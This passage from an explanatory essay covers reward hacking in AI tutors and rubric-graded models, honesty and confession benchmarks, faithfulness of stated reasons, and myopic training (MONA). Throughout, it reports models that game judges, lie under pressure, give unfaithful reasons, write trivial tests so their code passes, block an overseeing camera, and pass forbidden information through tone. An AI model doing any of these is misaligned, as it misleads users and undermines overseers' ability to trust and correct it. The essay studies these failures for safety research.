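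In the 2025 experiment, giving away the answer raised the solve rate because the test used the same problem and the student could look back at what the tutor had written. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) changed the test so that giving away the answer would no longer help.

The student is now tested on a problem it hasn't seen. If the lesson was about finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might ask for the same sum for 34,034. The method is the same, but knowing the first answer (53) doesn't help the student find the second (50). Before the test, the researchers also replace everything the tutor wrote with the word "(hidden)", so that only the student's own notes remain. To do well, the student must have written down reasoning that it can reuse.

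They measure the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

If the student solved the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 8 of 16 after it, the gain is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. If the student gets worse, the gain is just the drop. A judge model checks that the tutor doesn't hand over the solution and that what it teaches is correct. If the dialogue passes both checks, the reward is the gain, with a discount for long-winded tutoring. If it fails either one, the reward is −0.2, however much the student improved. This reward has no λ to balance against the solve rate, and the same settings worked for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters.

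Even this test had loopholes. During development, some tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. The answer then appeared in the student's own words, so it wasn't hidden. Other tutors sent empty chatter and got credit for whatever the student worked out alone. The final instructions tell the judge to reject any tutor that asks the student to repeat material the tutor supplied, or that never engages with the problem.

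To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers retrained the smallest tutor with one part missing each time. They then tested every version on new problems with the tutor's words hidden:

| Version of the tutor | Gain | Dialogues with handover | Correctness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | +0.25 | 31% | 4.19 |
| Without the two checks | +0.23 | 61% | 3.43 |
| Trained with tutor's words visible | +0.24 | 13% | 3.99 |
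| Trained with tests on the same problem | +0.23 | 47% | 3.30 |

The 13% in the third row is unreliable. That tutor often used up its space on private reasoning, so 27% of its turns reached the student blank, and a blank turn can't reveal anything.

The student's measured gains were almost identical across the four versions of the tutor, so they didn't show how differently the versions taught. Without the checks, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often and scored lower for correctness. A separate model that compares tutors with human teachers rated the full design above the human in 78% of cases, compared with 56% to 65% for the other versions.

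### Why the tutor kept telling

Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward. They generate sixteen dialogues about each problem, and training reinforces the ones with the higher rewards. Suppose that eight of the sixteen hand over the answer and eight don't, and that the student gains about 0.24 either way. Training then favours neither group. Under the new test, handing over the answer no longer helped the tutor, but a tutor that already did it could continue, because only the checks lowered the reward for doing so.

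This fits the earlier point that removing a control incentive doesn't remove the influence. But the evidence that the tutor was keeping an old habit is weaker than it looks. The small model's handover rate before training was 17%, but 70% of its turns were blank, so nobody knows how often it would have given answers away if it had always replied. The 14-billion-parameter model is a clearer case, because it handed over the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and in 32% after training with the checks.

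The same reasoning helps explain which teaching habits changed. For the largest tutor, the researchers classified every turn on a separate set of tutoring scenarios, with a different simulated student. Supplying answers fell from 15.5% of the tutor's moves to 2.2%, as the checks required. Asking the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although the tutor wasn't explicitly rewarded for it, presumably because a student who explains a step produces notes it can use later. Encouragement stayed rare, going from 1.7% to 2.0%, because it didn't affect the reward.

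Setting independent work, however, fell to 0%. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help and let pupils practise alone, which helps them over many problems. In training, each dialogue covered one problem and ended with a test, so the test always came too early to measure this benefit. Under the researchers' rule, a useless move should survive if it doesn't lower the score. Setting work probably did lower it, because a dialogue allows only eleven tutor turns and a turn spent setting work can't be used for a question that raises the score. This resembles the Kenyan teachers' exam preparation, except that the tutor dropped a good practice completely. A longer series of lessons before the test might bring independent work back, but this experiment didn't try that.

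### The earlier tutor, measured again

Macina and colleagues also ran their new test on the 2025 tutor and found handover in 83% of its dialogues. The earlier paper reported 5.4% for the version trained with the heaviest penalty. The later paper doesn't explain the difference or say which version was tested. If it was a version trained with little or no penalty, that would explain part of the gap.

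But most of the gap probably comes from the measurement. The tutor's starting model, before any training, scored 29.3% in the first paper and 93% in the second, so training can't explain that difference. The second paper used a different judge, different instructions for the tutor and a stricter definition. The first definition mainly covered revealing the full answer or solving key steps without involving the student. The second also counts naming the method before the student has made an attempt, even inside a question such as "what do you get when you factor out x?". A tutor that had learned to lead students with such questions could pass the first judge and fail the second.

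Training with the largest penalty cut handover by four fifths under the first standard, but under the second the tutor is only about ten percentage points better than the model it started from. So the tutor may have learned what the first judge counted as handover, and not much about leaving the thinking to the student. Different judges also scored the 2026 tutors in training and in the final tests, which offers some protection, but another new definition could change those numbers too.

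### From handover to manipulation

Neither experiment involved human learners. The simulated student never changes, so "learning" means only that the text of a conversation helps it with the next problem. It doesn't get bored or forget the lesson over time. Each of the four small tutors was also trained only once. The difference between 61% and 31% is too large to be explained by which problems were in the test, but a second training run might have produced tutors that behave differently.

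Neither experiment was designed to measure deception. Answer handover is at most loosely related to manipulation, because a tutor that says "the answer is 53" is being open and truthful, and the pupil knows what has happened, even though she hasn't learned much. Handover is also easier to prevent, because the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next, so testing the pupil on a new problem is enough to remove the benefit.

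A misleading belief can carry over to a new problem. Suppose the tutor teaches the shortcut for fractions with a 1 on top and claims that it always works. If the lesson was on 1/2 + 1/3, the new problem might be 1/4 + 1/5, and the pupil would use the shortcut to get 9/20, which is correct. Hiding the tutor's words makes no difference, because the pupil has written the rule in her own notes. Only the check for correctness could stop this, and only if the judge notices the false claim. In the 2026 experiment the judge had the correct answer to the problem, but for the inspector's bridge neither the test nor the judge would have a correct answer.

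## Can an explanation be scored for truth and honesty?

No judge knows whether the inspector's bridge will stand, but a judge can still assess some qualities of an explanation besides its correctness.

It helps to separate five properties. An explanation has **truth** if its claims fit the world, and **honesty** if they fit what the system itself holds true. It has **faithfulness** if the reasons it gives are the ones that really produced the system's answer. **Completeness** means that nothing important is missing, and **clarity** means that the learner can follow it. A judge needs different information to score each one:

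| Property | What the judge needs | Fractions tutor | Bridge explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The facts | A calculator | Decades of storms and metal fatigue |
| Honesty | The system's answer to the same question when nothing pushes it either way | Its answer, in a separate conversation, to "does this shortcut always work?" | Its answer, in a separate conversation, to "will the deck hold if a cable snaps?" |
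| Faithfulness | The system's choices when the inputs change | Rarely matters | Whether it picks the same cables when prices change |
| Completeness | Everything relevant that the text could have included | The syllabus | All ten wind tests |
| Clarity | The text and a fair idea of the reader | What a ten-year-old knows | What an engineer knows |

Faithfulness rarely matters to the pupil, who wants to know why denominators have to match, not how a neural network arrived at 5/6. But it matters a lot to the inspector. If the AI chose thin cables because they were cheap and then wrote three pages on their strength, every sentence could be true and the inspector still wouldn't know what to worry about.

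Clarity is the easiest of the five to score, because a judge can do it without knowing whether any of the text is true. That becomes a problem when developers add all five scores into one number.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

The simplest way to score an explanation is to compare the system's answer with a reference answer. This works better for the final answer in a fractions lesson than for the explanation leading to it, and automated judges can misgrade even the final answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges sometimes accepted a response that consisted only of an opener such as "Solution", even though they had the reference answer. In the worst cases, they accepted up to 80% of these empty responses.

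For longer texts, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached. A language model reads the explanation and marks each criterion as met or not. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

reward = points earned / points available

Suppose the rubric for a fractions lesson gives 3 points if every claim is true, 3 for a worked example, 2 for short sentences and 2 for a picture. One tutor teaches the false shortcut with a worked example, short sentences and a picture. Another teaches the common denominator with a worked example, but in long sentences and without a picture.

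| Lesson | True (3) | Worked example (3) | Short sentences (2) | Picture (2) | Weighted sum | With a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False shortcut | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Common denominator | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under the weighted sum, clarity makes up for the falsehood. Raising truth to 5 points would put the honest lesson ahead, 8 to 7, but adding a 2-point criterion that only the shortcut lesson meets would put that lesson back in front, 9 to 8. A gate avoids this by multiplying the whole reward by zero if any claim is false, as in the checks on the 2026 tutors.

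A gate also has drawbacks. If the judge misses the false claim, the gate does nothing. If the judge objects to the pizza picture because it fails for negative fractions, a good lesson gets zero. On a hard topic every attempt might fail, and then a nearly correct explanation gets the same reward as nonsense. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a softer version, in which the reward drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.

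*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the weighted sum failing in medical advice. Researchers trained a small language model on rubrics for medical questions. Its score on a standard set of rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors wrote and training never used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

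The researchers could detect the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and scored them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and rewording an answer changed it by about the same amount.

The researchers then sorted the criteria into a few groups. A group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a condition that voided the group, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the standard rubrics. Both scores were better than with the weighted sum, but the untrained model scored much higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1. The researchers call this a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of what the standard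 rubrics require.

### Learning what the judge likes

One problem is that judges make mistakes, and models can learn to exploit them during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with one language model as the judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models re-mark the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credits on medical questions at the start of training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise over training.

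In about a third of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to text that did only one of the two things the criterion asked for. In about a fifth, it gave credit to text that was merely on the right topic. An AI explaining a bridge could exploit both kinds of mistake by mentioning metal fatigue often without ever calculating it.

A better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge in training, then had the outside models compare the trained model's medical answers with the untrained model's. The outside models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

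Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics usually ask for. In a sample of 500 questions, about 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. It's easy to write "mentions metal fatigue" on a checklist, and much harder to list every false thing someone could write about it. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained each model only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes part of the problem to adding up the points, since regrouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of what training had lost.

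Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever the text had some irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself, so that they would know which flaw to look for. On a medical benchmark, an untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without the bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. Models exploited the bonus in six of the eight set-ups, and they tended to start sooner when the feature was already correlated with good answers. This pattern is loose, with only six cases, but it is worrying for explanations. If confident explanations are more often right early in training, the system may learn to sound confident and keep doing so when the content is wrong.

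One proposed repair is to use more than one judge, so that a trick has to fool all of them. This helps less if the judges share weaknesses, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Another is to keep a judge out of training and use it to decide when to stop. With the weak judge, the medical model's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, with no sign of a problem in the training reward.

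Developers can also change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. *CARE* (2026) adds new criteria during training to catch tricks, and breaking any of them sets the reward to zero. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each step, so the criteria the system trains against keep changing. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best.

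These repairs help a judge use the information it already has, but they can't supply the fact about the bridge that nobody knows. That is why scoring honesty instead of truth is attractive.

### Accuracy without honesty

An explainer that unknowingly relies on a wrong laboratory figure is honest but inaccurate. One that calculates a 5% chance that a bridge will collapse and tells the inspector there is no danger is dishonest, even if the bridge turns out to be safe.

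*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures truth and honesty separately. For each of 1,500 factual questions, the researchers give a model a task that tempts it to state something false, such as writing a press statement for a client the truth would embarrass. They also ask it about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. The researchers write situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, rather than trying to detect intent.

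*The MASK Benchmark* tested 30 models and found none that was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. The remaining cases included evasions as well as lies, but Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The paper's online announcement makes only the weaker claim that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

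These models are from early 2025, and some later ones do far better. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Code World Model scores around 45% for honesty, similar to most of the models it was compared with, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 88.3%. So a model can score high on honesty, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it.

MASK is a test. If it were used as a reward, a system could close the gap between S and B either by telling the truth under pressure or by giving the same false answer in the neutral conversation. Comparing S with B wouldn't show which it had done, and in the bridge example nobody could tell by other means either.

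### A separate reward for confessing

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different way of rewarding honesty, which Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried. After the model gives its main answer, the researchers ask it for a report on that answer, called a confession. The model has to list every instruction the answer should have followed, stated or implied, assess whether the answer followed each one, and note anything uncertain. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty. That score never changes the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

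*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty can be the easier way to score well, even though the judge of the confession could be as easy to fool as the judge of the answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. When it writes its confession, it might also have a 50% chance of getting away with a lie. But it can point to the exact line where it cheated, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying.

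OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way misbehaved without confessing 4.4% of the time. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that goes unreported must be higher. For example, if the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, it failed to confess in about one in nine of those. In later results from Barak and colleagues, training improved confessions on most tests but seemed to make them worse on one about deliberately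 underperforming. Models can also make false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, which had no training in confession, admitted to habits it had never been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

A confession could be very useful to the inspector. An explainer that wrote as though it had run the fatigue simulation, when it hadn't, would gain by admitting this in its confession. But she would have to see the confession, because the method leaves the misleading explanation and its reward unchanged. The method also covers only failures the system can recognise. Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and a wrong belief about steel would be an error of that kind. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer questions honestly without mentioning things nobody thought to ask about. The confession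 may therefore omit flattery unless the instructions include "do not flatter the inspector" or the model infers that rule.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The inspector may also ask why the AI chose this design. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish **faithfulness**, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from **plausibility**, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when something important depends on it. A judge who has only the text can score only its plausibility, so rewarding "good reasons" based on that score would train the explainer to be convincing. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

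To measure faithfulness, a judge has to change the input and see what the system does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked each for a decision and a reason. Other models then predicted what each model would decide about a slightly different profile, with and without reading its reason. If the reason is the real one, reading it should make the predictions more accurate. The score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest improvement possible, as with the 2026 tutors' gain, so going from 70% to 80% would score a third.

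The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own reasons helped more than reasons that other, sometimes stronger, models wrote for the same decisions, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that other models lack.

But 5% to 15% of the reasons misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

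Other results are less encouraging. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a gap between what open-weight reasoning models write in their working and what they say in their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed single steps from models' written reasoning and found that general-purpose models needed fewer than 18% of the steps to reach their answer. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 74% to 88% on five of six tasks, so the share varies a lot between models.

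*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, and that existing tests don't suit this kind of explanation. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the advantage Mayne and colleagues found for models' own reasons. Still, a reason that helps prediction on average may be wrong about the one decision the inspector cares about.

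If the AI rejected another design because it lacked wind data, she could test that decision directly by supplying some data and asking again. Rastogi (2026) ran this kind of test on small models, using questions about films and people, in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* In one group of models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but he found no clear effect in a second group.

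Rewarding faithfulness means running such tests throughout training. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that there can be no fixed answer key, because the right answer depends on how the model being trained makes its decisions, and training keeps changing that.

### The same text and two readers

Suppose a judge who has everything in the table gives full marks to a lesson on adding fractions. The lesson is true and clear, leaves out nothing important, and tells the pupil to make the denominators match before adding the numerators. One pupil turns 1/2 + 1/3 into 3/6 + 2/6 and gets 5/6. Another makes the denominators match by writing 1/6 + 1/6 and gets 2/6. Both read the same lesson, so any score that developers calculate from its text alone is the same for both.

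A rubric can include a criterion for warning against that mistake once someone has noticed it, but pupils will make others. They also draw conclusions that the explanation doesn't state, so a tutor can mislead them with carefully chosen true facts.

The inspector might read an accurate forty-page report on the bridge and sign it because it is long and looks professional, while a colleague might sign it because she reran the fatigue calculation on page twelve. Only the colleague was persuaded by the strength of the reasons, and a judge who scores the report can't tell which of them is reading it.

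## Does approving one step at a time prevent longer schemes?

Suppose a judge scores each turn of a fractions lesson without ever seeing the pupil's test. An AI tutor could still do something in its first turn that makes a high score easier to get in its second, and ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce the first turn for that later score too. **Myopic training** reinforces each step only for its own reward.

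### Hugh and Arthur

The idea goes back to a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur played chess, it would look for moves that Hugh would think are good, instead of looking for moves that win as an ordinary chess program does.

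Such a rating is a form of **approval**, which a judge gives to an action before seeing its consequences, or without regard to them. Christiano accepts that approval has a drawback. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can do. But Arthur only has to predict Hugh's rating, and that can be the rating Hugh would give after hours of thought, with computers and assistants to help him.

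In return, Christiano expects mistakes to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and somebody soon notices. By contrast, an AI with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and one of Christiano's biggest doubts is whether anyone could build a clever approval-directed agent without also giving it internal goals.

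The rating scale matters too. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance it will collapse, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for waiting and −100 for driving into the river, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur waits. Someone who approves explanations of a bridge design needs a similar scale, because a false claim about the cables can do far more harm than a dull paragraph.

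### Two turns with a tutor

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), an approval-based training method meant to prevent **multi-step reward hacking**. In this kind of hacking, a system earns a high reward through a plan its designers wouldn't want, and at least two steps of the plan are each necessary but not enough on their own.

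Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA chooses the action to maximise

Iᵢ + Aᵢ

where I is the reward for the immediate result and A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer tries to look ahead.

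For example, a tutor could open a fractions lesson by explaining why the denominators have to match. The pupil asks a hard question, the tutor gives a decent answer, and the judge gives each turn an approval score of 0.7. The tutor could instead open by persuading the pupil that errors don't matter. The judge finds this a little odd and gives it 0.6. But the pupil no longer objects to anything, so the second turn goes smoothly and earns 1.0.

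| Opening | First turn | Second turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why denominators have to match | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Persuades her that errors don't matter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favors the scheme because its total reward is higher. Discounting later rewards doesn't help much, because the scheme still wins whenever the discount factor γ is more than a third. Myopic training counts only the reward for the current step, so it favors the honest opening, which scores 0.7 against the scheme's 0.6. This works even if the judge doesn't notice the scheme, as long as she likes the honest opening slightly better.

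Suppose the tutor gives a warm speech about not being afraid of mistakes. It sounds like good teaching, so the judge gives it 0.8 instead of 0.6. Myopic training then favors the scheme, because its first turn scores higher than the honest one. The later 1.0 doesn't affect this result, but the pupil still ends up thinking that errors don't matter.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that, at each step, a MONA system can have a control incentive over the immediate result of its action and over that step's reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary system can also have one over later states and rewards. Under MONA, later rewards don't count towards the choice of action, so the diagram has no path from the action through later states to anything the system is trying to increase.

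The theorem leaves the system with an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will avoid multi-step schemes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a short-sighted system can set one up "by accident" if the first step happens to score well on its own. They think this is much less dangerous than a system searching for schemes, because bad plans that look good are hard to find by chance. This argument is less reassuring for teaching, because bad advice that sounds kind is common.

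### Tests that were too easy

The main experiment resembles a tutor writing its own quiz. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain English, such as writing a function that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. In its first turn, it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and in its second turn it wrote code to pass them.

A fixed copy of the model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the score for the tests.

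A model could exploit this by writing ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles. A one-line program that always answers "true" would pass all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They ran the training ten times each with ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the code also reinforced the tests. The model was already good at such problems, so they prompted it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve it. They measured the code's actual quality with separate, high-quality tests that didn't affect the reward.

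Models given ordinary training wrote simple tests and code that passed them without solving the whole problem. They earned more of the measured reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did worse on the separate tests. Both kinds of model tried this during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues say that ordinary training also led to this behavior without the "bad programmer" prompt, though in that case MONA taught the model nothing new.

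This is good evidence that cutting the link between turns can matter, because everything else in the reward stayed the same. But the design may have made the trick unusually attractive. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, or between 0.2 and 1 for typical answers, while the code could earn at most 1 from the tests. Code that passes trivial tests can be very short, so ordinary training favoured trivial tests both because they were easy to pass and because they reduced the length penalty.

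MONA also didn't directly reward the model for writing varied tests. The scorer didn't measure coverage, so ten tests on isosceles triangles and ten on triangles of every kind could both get full marks. The good tests therefore probably came from habits the model already had, much like the habits that Macina and colleagues' tutors kept after training. If the model had started out writing trivial tests, MONA might have changed very little.

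The researchers also tried a toy game on a small grid. An agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and scored twice, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from DeepMind's released data for a version with a neural network. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and 0% with MONA, and the MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Because these figures come from DeepMind's own files, they aren't an independent repetition of the experiment.

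In a third experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass itself information it wasn't supposed to use, but MONA did not.

### Approval from a simulated outcome

Asking a judge to predict whether a step will help is slow and uncertain. It seems easier to let a simulation finish the task and check the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by having a frozen copy of the model complete the task after the first step, then using its result as the approval for that step.

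Multi-step reward hacking came back even though the training was still myopic. The model learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of its writing. The frozen copy used that information to do better, which raised the approval for the first step. This gave the model the same reason to cooperate with the copy that it had previously had to cooperate with its own later self.

After each of the tutor's turns in a fractions lesson, developers might run a simulated pupil through the rest of the lesson and a test, then use her mark as the approval. If most of the test's fractions have a 1 on top, teaching the false shortcut earns more approval than teaching the common denominator, even in the tutor's first turn, so myopic training reinforces it. This is an end-state reward, even though the developers call it approval. Approval avoids this problem only if the approver doesn't consult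 the learner's later test, whether the learner is real or simulated.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Each has an equivalent in teaching:

| How the approver scores a turn | In a fractions lesson | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the approver finish the task | A teacher asks whether she could continue the lesson from here | She rejects good moves that she couldn't follow up herself |
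| Predicts how useful it will be if the AI continues | A teacher judges whether the tutor is on a good path | She misses benefits that she can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor | Experts bet on the pupil's mark | They foresee that the shortcut will work and don't mention that it is false |
| Finishes the task and uses the result | A teacher takes over with a simulated pupil and uses her mark | The tutor nudges the teacher towards the shortcut |
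| Has the AI finish the task in a simulation | The tutor teaches a simulated pupil to the end | The incentives are nearly those of ordinary training |
| Uses the real result | The pupil sits the test | This is ordinary training |

The main experiments with language models used the second way, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right one in many cases. The frozen copy is a version of the fourth way. They argue for the rest of the ranking but leave it for others to test.

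Outcomes can also come to affect the reward gradually. If a teacher sees the pupils' test marks every Friday and starts giving more approval to whatever came before the high ones, the tutor's effect on those marks eventually influences its reward. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the rewards within one run of a task. A teacher can avoid the problem by learning what works from other people's lessons, which the tutor can't affect.

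### What the approver has to foresee

MONA can make a system less capable, because the system won't learn plans whose value the approver can't see. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

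Good teachers also do things that help only later. A teacher might let a pupil struggle with 1/2 + 1/3 before explaining it, because the explanation will mean more once the pupil has seen her own method fail. Suppose a judge sees only a confused pupil and gives this first step 0.5, and the explanation that follows earns 1.0. Explaining straight away earns 0.8 for the first step and 0.6 for the second. Ordinary training adds up the scores, so it favors letting the pupil struggle (1.5 versus 1.4), while myopic training compares only the scores for the first step and favors explaining straight away (0.8 versus 0.5).

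The good lesson and the scheme both score low on the first turn and very high on the second. Myopic training discourages both, and favours the good lesson only if the judge recognises its benefit in advance. For example, a judge who has taught fractions for years might give the struggle a score of 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of foresight can be enough. If the approval always equals the reward that an expert could expect to earn from that point on, a MONA system will do at least as well as the expert by that measure. At every step, it takes the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. If the approval instead reflects what the best possible strategy would earn, MONA finds that strategy.

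These proofs assume perfect estimates. An experienced teacher can probably estimate well enough when teaching fractions, but nobody has much experience with which sequence of explanations gives an inspector a sound understanding of the new bridge.

An advantage of rewarding approval instead of outcomes is that approval can reflect benefits expected after the last reward. Ordinary training counts only benefits that arrive before then, which is probably why Macina and colleagues' tutors stopped setting independent work. A teacher can approve of independent work today because she expects it to help next month.

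Developers could also compromise by training the AI on the rewards from the next few steps as well as the approval. In the grid game, counting rewards from more steps helped agents whose approval was unreliable, but agents blocked the camera again when too many steps were counted.

A person can't rate every turn of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to give the approval. Heath tried this in the grid game, using two simple models. One predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

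That result is weak evidence about safety. An agent that usually fails at the task gets few chances to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might improve the agent or bring the cheating back.

### Planning without a reward for it

Richard Ngo objected to myopic training in 2020, arguing that a model trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his argument. If the judge approves of actions that she expects to turn out well, the model has to predict how they will turn out, or at least how she thinks they will. So the training may still produce a system that is good at long-range planning and could use that skill in ways the judge didn't intend.

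Ngo also argued that ordinary training could produce the same behaviour, because developers can convert any approval score into an ordinary reward:

reward now = approval now − best approval available at the next turn

In the two-turn lesson, the honest opening gets 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and its second turn gets 0.7, because there is no later approval to subtract, for a total of 0.7. The scheme gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and then 1.0, for a total of 0.6. The honest lesson now earns more under ordinary training too, because the later approvals cancel out, leaving only the first. On this view, the safety comes from the quality of the approval, and a better reward could provide anything that myopia does.

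Myopic training also makes the judge's job harder. For example, she has to rate an email the AI has sent before anyone answers it. With ordinary training, she could wait for the reply before rewarding the AI.

One reply is that people's mistakes matter more than what they could do with perfect information. A small error in a reward can make an extreme plan the best way to score, while a small error in approval usually makes the system act slightly worse than it should. A judge can also refuse to approve a strange step even if she doesn't know where it leads. But this reply is weaker if she decides by predicting the outcome and judging how good it would be, because her approval may then contain the same mistakes as a reward would.

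The test-writing experiment supports part of the case for myopia. Both methods used the same flawed scores, but the myopic one led to better code. Developers could in theory have written a reward that made ordinary training safe, but they would have had to know what was wrong with the scores, and MONA didn't require that knowledge.

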